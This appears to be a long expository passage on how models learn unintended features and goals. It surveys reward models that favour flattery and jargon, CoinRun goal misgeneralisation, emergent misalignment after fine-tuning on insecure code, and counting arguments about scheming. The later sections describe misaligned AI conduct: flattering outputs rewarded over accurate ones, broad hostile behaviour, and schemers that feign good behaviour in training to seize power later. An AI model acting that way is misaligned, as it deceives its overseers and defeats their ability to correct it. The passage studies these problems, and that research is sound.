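In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on four tasks with published human data from earlier studies. In one task, models had to recognise objects from 80 filled silhouettes, which contain no texture or internal detail. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten people who had done the same task.

The researchers also checked whether models and people made mistakes on the same silhouettes. Some overlap happens by chance, so they used the score

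κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a model and a person are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of silhouettes and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

Only four of the 34 models were as consistent with people as people were with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared little of their pattern of mistakes, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly matched the human level of consistency.

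The title overstates the result. Across all 45 models, accuracy and consistency with people had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models tended to make slightly more human-like mistakes, though accuracy is a poor guide to similarity. The measurements are also rough, since a model that gets 95% of 80 silhouettes right leaves only four mistakes to compare.

No model type was closest to people on every task. Among models that only encode images, those trained without labels best matched human judgements of colour, while those trained on images with text best matched judgements of shape and object meaning. The rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so a model that groups colours as people do may not group objects as they do.

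*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports more favourable results. It compared models with human ratings of how similar different rocks look. Vision-language models matched people most closely, followed by the image encoders of CLIP models and then by classifiers trained only on images. Larger models usually matched people better, with some notable exceptions. These results are for average similarities between categories of rock. For individual pairs of pictures, every model's agreement with people was modest, but most pairs had only one or two human ratings, too few to be reliable.

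The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the difference between their results. A model can learn that two categories of rock look alike without making the same mistakes as people on a particular silhouette. Larger models may therefore better match the broad structure of human similarity judgements but still differ from people on individual pictures.

### What training on human judgements changes

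Researchers can also adjust a model to match human judgements. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this for many networks using the THINGS odd-one-out answers. It applied a linear transformation to each network's features, which can stretch, shrink or mix them but can't add information that the network lacks. It then compared the networks' tables of distances between all 1,854 pictures. The correlations between different networks' tables were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before the adjustment and much higher afterwards, because fitting to the same human data had moved the networks' features towards a shared structure.

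Many of the differences between these networks therefore came from how strongly they weighted their features, rather than which features they had. Last-layer retraining also works by reweighting existing features. But fitting the networks to human answers makes it harder to tell which was most like people to begin with, because if very different networks all match those answers well afterward, the match is partly a product of the fitting.

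Training on the human judgements collected for *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* improved vision-language models on other benchmarks of perceptual similarity. But such training doesn't determine which features a later classifier will use. People can see both a cow and the grass around it in a photograph, so a representation that matches their judgements should contain both, and a classifier trained on it to recognise cows could still rely on the grass.

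## Unintended features and goals in language models and agents

A language model can rely on a cue that merely accompanies meaning, much as an image classifier can rely on the grass around a cow. One such cue is the order of nouns, verbs and other types of word in a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use this order in place of meaning.

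### Sentence form in place of meaning

The researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work. Each type of fact had its own sentence form. For example, a country fact could link the place to the country with the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers kept the sentences this vague so that individual words wouldn't reveal the type of fact.

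They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these examples. Language models usually have too few parameters to memorise their main training text, but this dataset was small enough to memorise easily.

In the test, the models had to complete facts in the usual sentence form and in a form borrowed from another type of fact. The wording also varied. Some versions replaced words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same grammatical type, and others were paraphrases with a different structure. For example, the antonym version of "Where is Paris located?" is "Where is Paris undefined?" Each cell below gives the accuracy with the usual form, then with the borrowed one.

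| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonyms | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Antonyms | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Random words | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

In the first row, borrowing another form cut accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy as long as the form stayed the same. The sentences still had to be recognisable, since random words in the right order gave low accuracy.

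These figures are weaker evidence about ordinary language than they seem. The sentences were so vague that their form was often the best clue to which fact the researchers wanted, so it was reasonable for a model to learn to use form. The experiment shows that a learned form can outweigh the rest of the sentence, but not how often this happens with normal training data.

Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a public training collection that uses fixed prompt templates. One task was to judge whether a short message was positive or negative. When the researchers reworded the templates with synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% on familiar templates and 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

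Part of the drop comes from how the researchers sorted the templates. They counted a template as familiar for a message if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A template that fails with its exact wording will probably fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason. OLMo-2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the tasks, and the researchers didn't test reasoning models.

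### Reward models that favour style

Developers often train a language model to give answers that people like. Asking people to judge every answer would be too slow, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, on a sample of people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives too high a score to answers with some feature, the language model learns to include more of that feature in its answers.

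Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. They used 100 questions for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They then compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges.

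The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time and the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, so the models' rankings differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the rankings differed more than half the time. Across all five features, they differed 39.4% of the time on average.

The chat models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but their choices still differed from people's on many individual pairs.

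The reward models' training data helps explain their preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with those of a reward model. A modest tendency in the training data seems to have become stronger in the model.

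To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a standard benchmark. Removing the preference for length altogether can do harm, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two ways of reducing the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

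### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained by reinforcement learning becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of action that led to high reward. It can learn an unintended goal even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent acting capably in a new environment but getting little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal.

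Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels over 200 million steps and became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

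Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. They compared the agent with a program that can't see the level and picks at random between moving, jumping and ducking to the right.

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Blind program that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
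| Agent trained further on two guesses at the goal | 65.42% |
| Agent trained further after a person chose between the guesses | 71.70% |

The trained agent's success rate was 59%, only 3.63 points higher than that of a blind program, which does well because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference could come from the agent avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

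The last two rows are for a proprietary method from Armstrong's company. It uses unlabelled pictures from the new levels to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A person then picks one, because the training data can't determine which goal was intended.

More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed far fewer coins when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. As in the XOR problem, a small share of exceptions was enough for training to favour the intended feature.

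An agent can learn a shortcut even if it doesn't always work in training. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents still relied on location when the cheese's position in training varied within a region around the corner, until that region became quite large. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. After training with twice as many chests as keys, they collected every key they could find, even in levels with far more keys than they could use.

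### What behaviour reveals about a goal

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent behaves the same whether its goal is to get the coin, reach the end wall or keep moving right. Moving the coin distinguishes the first goal from the other two. To distinguish reaching the wall from moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

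But the agent also contained a second network, the critic, which guided training by estimating how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal of reaching the coin.

Each test rules out only goals that would have made the agent behave differently in that test. The agent might be following some other rule that also moves it to the right in all these levels. It might also have no goal in the ordinary sense, only a habit of pressing certain buttons when certain shapes are on the screen.

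*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals through behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does well at the corresponding task without further tuning. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it, and its behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes failures caused by a lack of skill.

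The definition is broad enough to cover a language model that asks an unnecessary question. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. The model could equally be copying the format of the examples, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

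Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction mathematically. They compared how probable a path would be if an agent were heading for a particular square of a grid with how probable it would be if the agent followed a fixed rule that reacts only to the type of square directly ahead. The calculation gave paths to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random before joining a memorised route. But the researchers generated these paths artificially, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also requires a list of possible goals in advance.

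Behaviour can still be regular enough to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs, and used its choices to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, even though training had not required such consistent preferences.

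In these mazes, shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent carries over therefore seems to depend on the objects as well as the architecture.

Brown and Young also trained most of the agents on a second goal after the first. Preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When both goals were red, the agents' preference for red grew stronger and they learned less about the second goal's shape. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably, so its last training objective was not enough to predict what it would pursue. The agents were small image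 networks in simple mazes, but developers also train chat models in several stages.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A later stage of training can also change behaviour that it never directly addresses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

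The effect isn't specific to code. The researchers also paired sets of 6,000 questions in other domains with incorrect advice. All the sets caused more broad misbehaviour than the insecure code, although the researchers attribute the difference to how they generated the advice. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

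According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original experiments found no such effect after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The code's content therefore can't be the whole cause. Perhaps models learn something about the kind of assistant that would give a user vulnerable code without saying so.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar effect in Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts text and images. They fine-tuned it with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. With the largest adapter they report, the model's misalignment score was about 41 on text alone and 71 on tests that included images. Even a training mixture with 10% harmful data had a substantial effect.

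Other researchers doubt that the effect is as stable as these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed at first to remove the misbehaviour almost immediately, but most of this apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could push models into misbehaviour and back again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates change substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Narrow training can clearly have broad effects, but percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

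### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice in general. Under the compression formula, the narrow solution takes extra bits to describe, because it has to specify when the bad behaviour applies. No amount of bad medical advice in the training data would offset these extra bits, because both solutions predict it equally well. This would explain why models learn the broad solution, provided that it really is simpler for a pretrained network.

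Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution by trying different learning-rate schedules during fine-tuning. None of the strong runs behaved better on unrelated questions while fitting the training data as well or better. This suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach by ordinary means, but it doesn't show that no such solution exists or measure how much harder it is to learn.

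*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) supports the same conclusion across a wider range of settings. It compared how strongly models learned a behaviour in the training domain with how strongly the behaviour appeared in another domain. For each pair of domains, the results followed roughly the same line across model families, sizes, training settings and types of regularisation, as long as the fine-tuning changed every layer. Adjusting these settings therefore generally couldn't reduce the behaviour's spread to the other domain without also making the model learn it less well in the training domain.

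This also complicates Gulati and Raval's finding that misalignment in Gemma rose with the number of independent changes an adapter could make. If extra capacity were enough to confine the harmful behaviour to one domain, one might expect larger adapters to reduce the spread, but they probably also learn the behaviour more thoroughly.

Researchers can keep a behaviour narrower by also training the model on how to behave in other contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied behaviours that models learned in a fixed context, such as after a particular opening text. A behaviour spread less to other contexts if the one it was learned in was further from the model's default persona, or usual behaviour. A training penalty that preserved this default behaviour kept the new behaviour mostly within its context. The penalty gives the model information that the narrow dataset lacks, much as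 a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

What the model has already learned also matters. From the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict differences in behaviour afterwards. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some checkpoints (saved stages of a model's pretraining) more misaligned and others slightly safer. Whether the broad solution is easier must therefore depend partly on which features the network has when fine-tuning starts.

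### Counting arguments about goals

If training data can leave a goal undetermined, one might try to predict the outcome by counting the goals that fit the data. The online post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this argument. If the space that training draws from contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. In the post's example, a superintelligent AI could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival.

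The most disputed version is in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. He defines a schemer as a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's argument is that many long-term goals could motivate scheming, because power helps with most of them, while a narrower set of goals would make a model behave well without scheming. He thinks some version of this argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers.

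Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks overfit. Suppose a network has learned to answer yes or no about its training pictures and is then given 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer, all compatible with the training data, and fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of them gets at least 90 pictures right. Judging by this count, the network should do no better than guessing. Real networks often do far better, so the count must be a poor guide to what training produces.

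One reply is that researchers worked for years to prevent overfitting and have no comparable methods against scheming, so their success doesn't show that it was wrong to expect overfitting. The random-label experiment weakens this reply, because the same networks generalised from true labels even without explicit regularisation. But people had chosen those architectures partly because they do well on test sets. An ordinary test set couldn't help them choose designs that avoid scheming, since a competent schemer would also do well on it.

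A second reply is that Belrose and Pope should count parameter settings in their example, not functions. Most of the settings that fit the data may compute a simple function, as in the earlier single-neuron example. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a result by Buzaglo and colleagues that, like Madhow and Wang's, extends this idea to large networks.

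So counting can correctly predict that networks generalise, provided that it counts parameter settings. This doesn't support the conclusion about goals, because nobody knows how many settings of a large language model correspond to each goal, or even how to decide which goal a given setting has. Treating all goals as equally likely repeats the mistake of treating all functions as equally likely.

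The strongest objection is that, although networks rarely overfit badly, this can't show that they learn the intended goal, just as high test accuracy can't show that a classifier recognises cows. A network overfits when it does badly on new examples from the same source as its training data. The CoinRun agent didn't overfit, since it could finish new levels with the coin at the end, but it failed when the coin was elsewhere.

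But CoinRun doesn't support the counting argument either. A huge number of policies would reach the coin in every training level but do something strange when the coin was moved, such as standing still or turning back. If training had picked one of these at random, different runs should have produced different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues instead saw the same simple behaviour across several random seeds.

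### What a preference for simplicity settles

Simplicity bias is a good reason to reject the assumption that all goals that fit the data are equally likely, and the broader claim that a network might do anything outside its training data. But it does not imply that the network will learn the intended goal. "Move right" and "get the coin" are both simple goals, and the agent learned "move right" until a few training levels contradicted it. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a bias that suits one kind of problem can be wrong for another.

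Carlsmith's report also contains a version of the argument that assumes simplicity bias. If goals that lead to scheming greatly outnumber those that don't, the simplest goal overall may well be one that leads to scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of each goal's description is a random number between 0 and 100 bits. The shortest of 99 schemer goals would then average 1 bit, while the shortest of 9 other goals would average 10 bits.

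This version no longer requires every goal to be equally likely, but it does require the two sets of goals to have similar ranges of complexity, which is doubtful. Goals that people want may be easy for a language model to represent, because human text is full of them. A schemer also has to work out that it is in training and that good behaviour will serve its goals later. This could take extra mechanisms, but a capable model may need most of them for other tasks anyway. As with the weights in the earlier linear model, whether the ranges are similar depends on how one measures simplicity, and researchers have not agreed on a measure for the goals of a language model.

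Carlsmith is torn. Schemer-like goals seem worryingly common to him, provided that scheming is a good strategy for most of them. But he also finds scheming a rather specific explanation for a model's good performance, one that requires several conditions to hold. He adds that if training actively works against schemers, this might quickly outweigh how common their goals are.

Scheming is harder to train away than the habit of moving right. In CoinRun, the designers could move the coin and let the reward correct the agent. A perfect schemer would answer as an honest model would in every situation the designers could set up, so no training example would penalise it. An imperfect schemer would sometimes slip, and training could then act on its mistakes.
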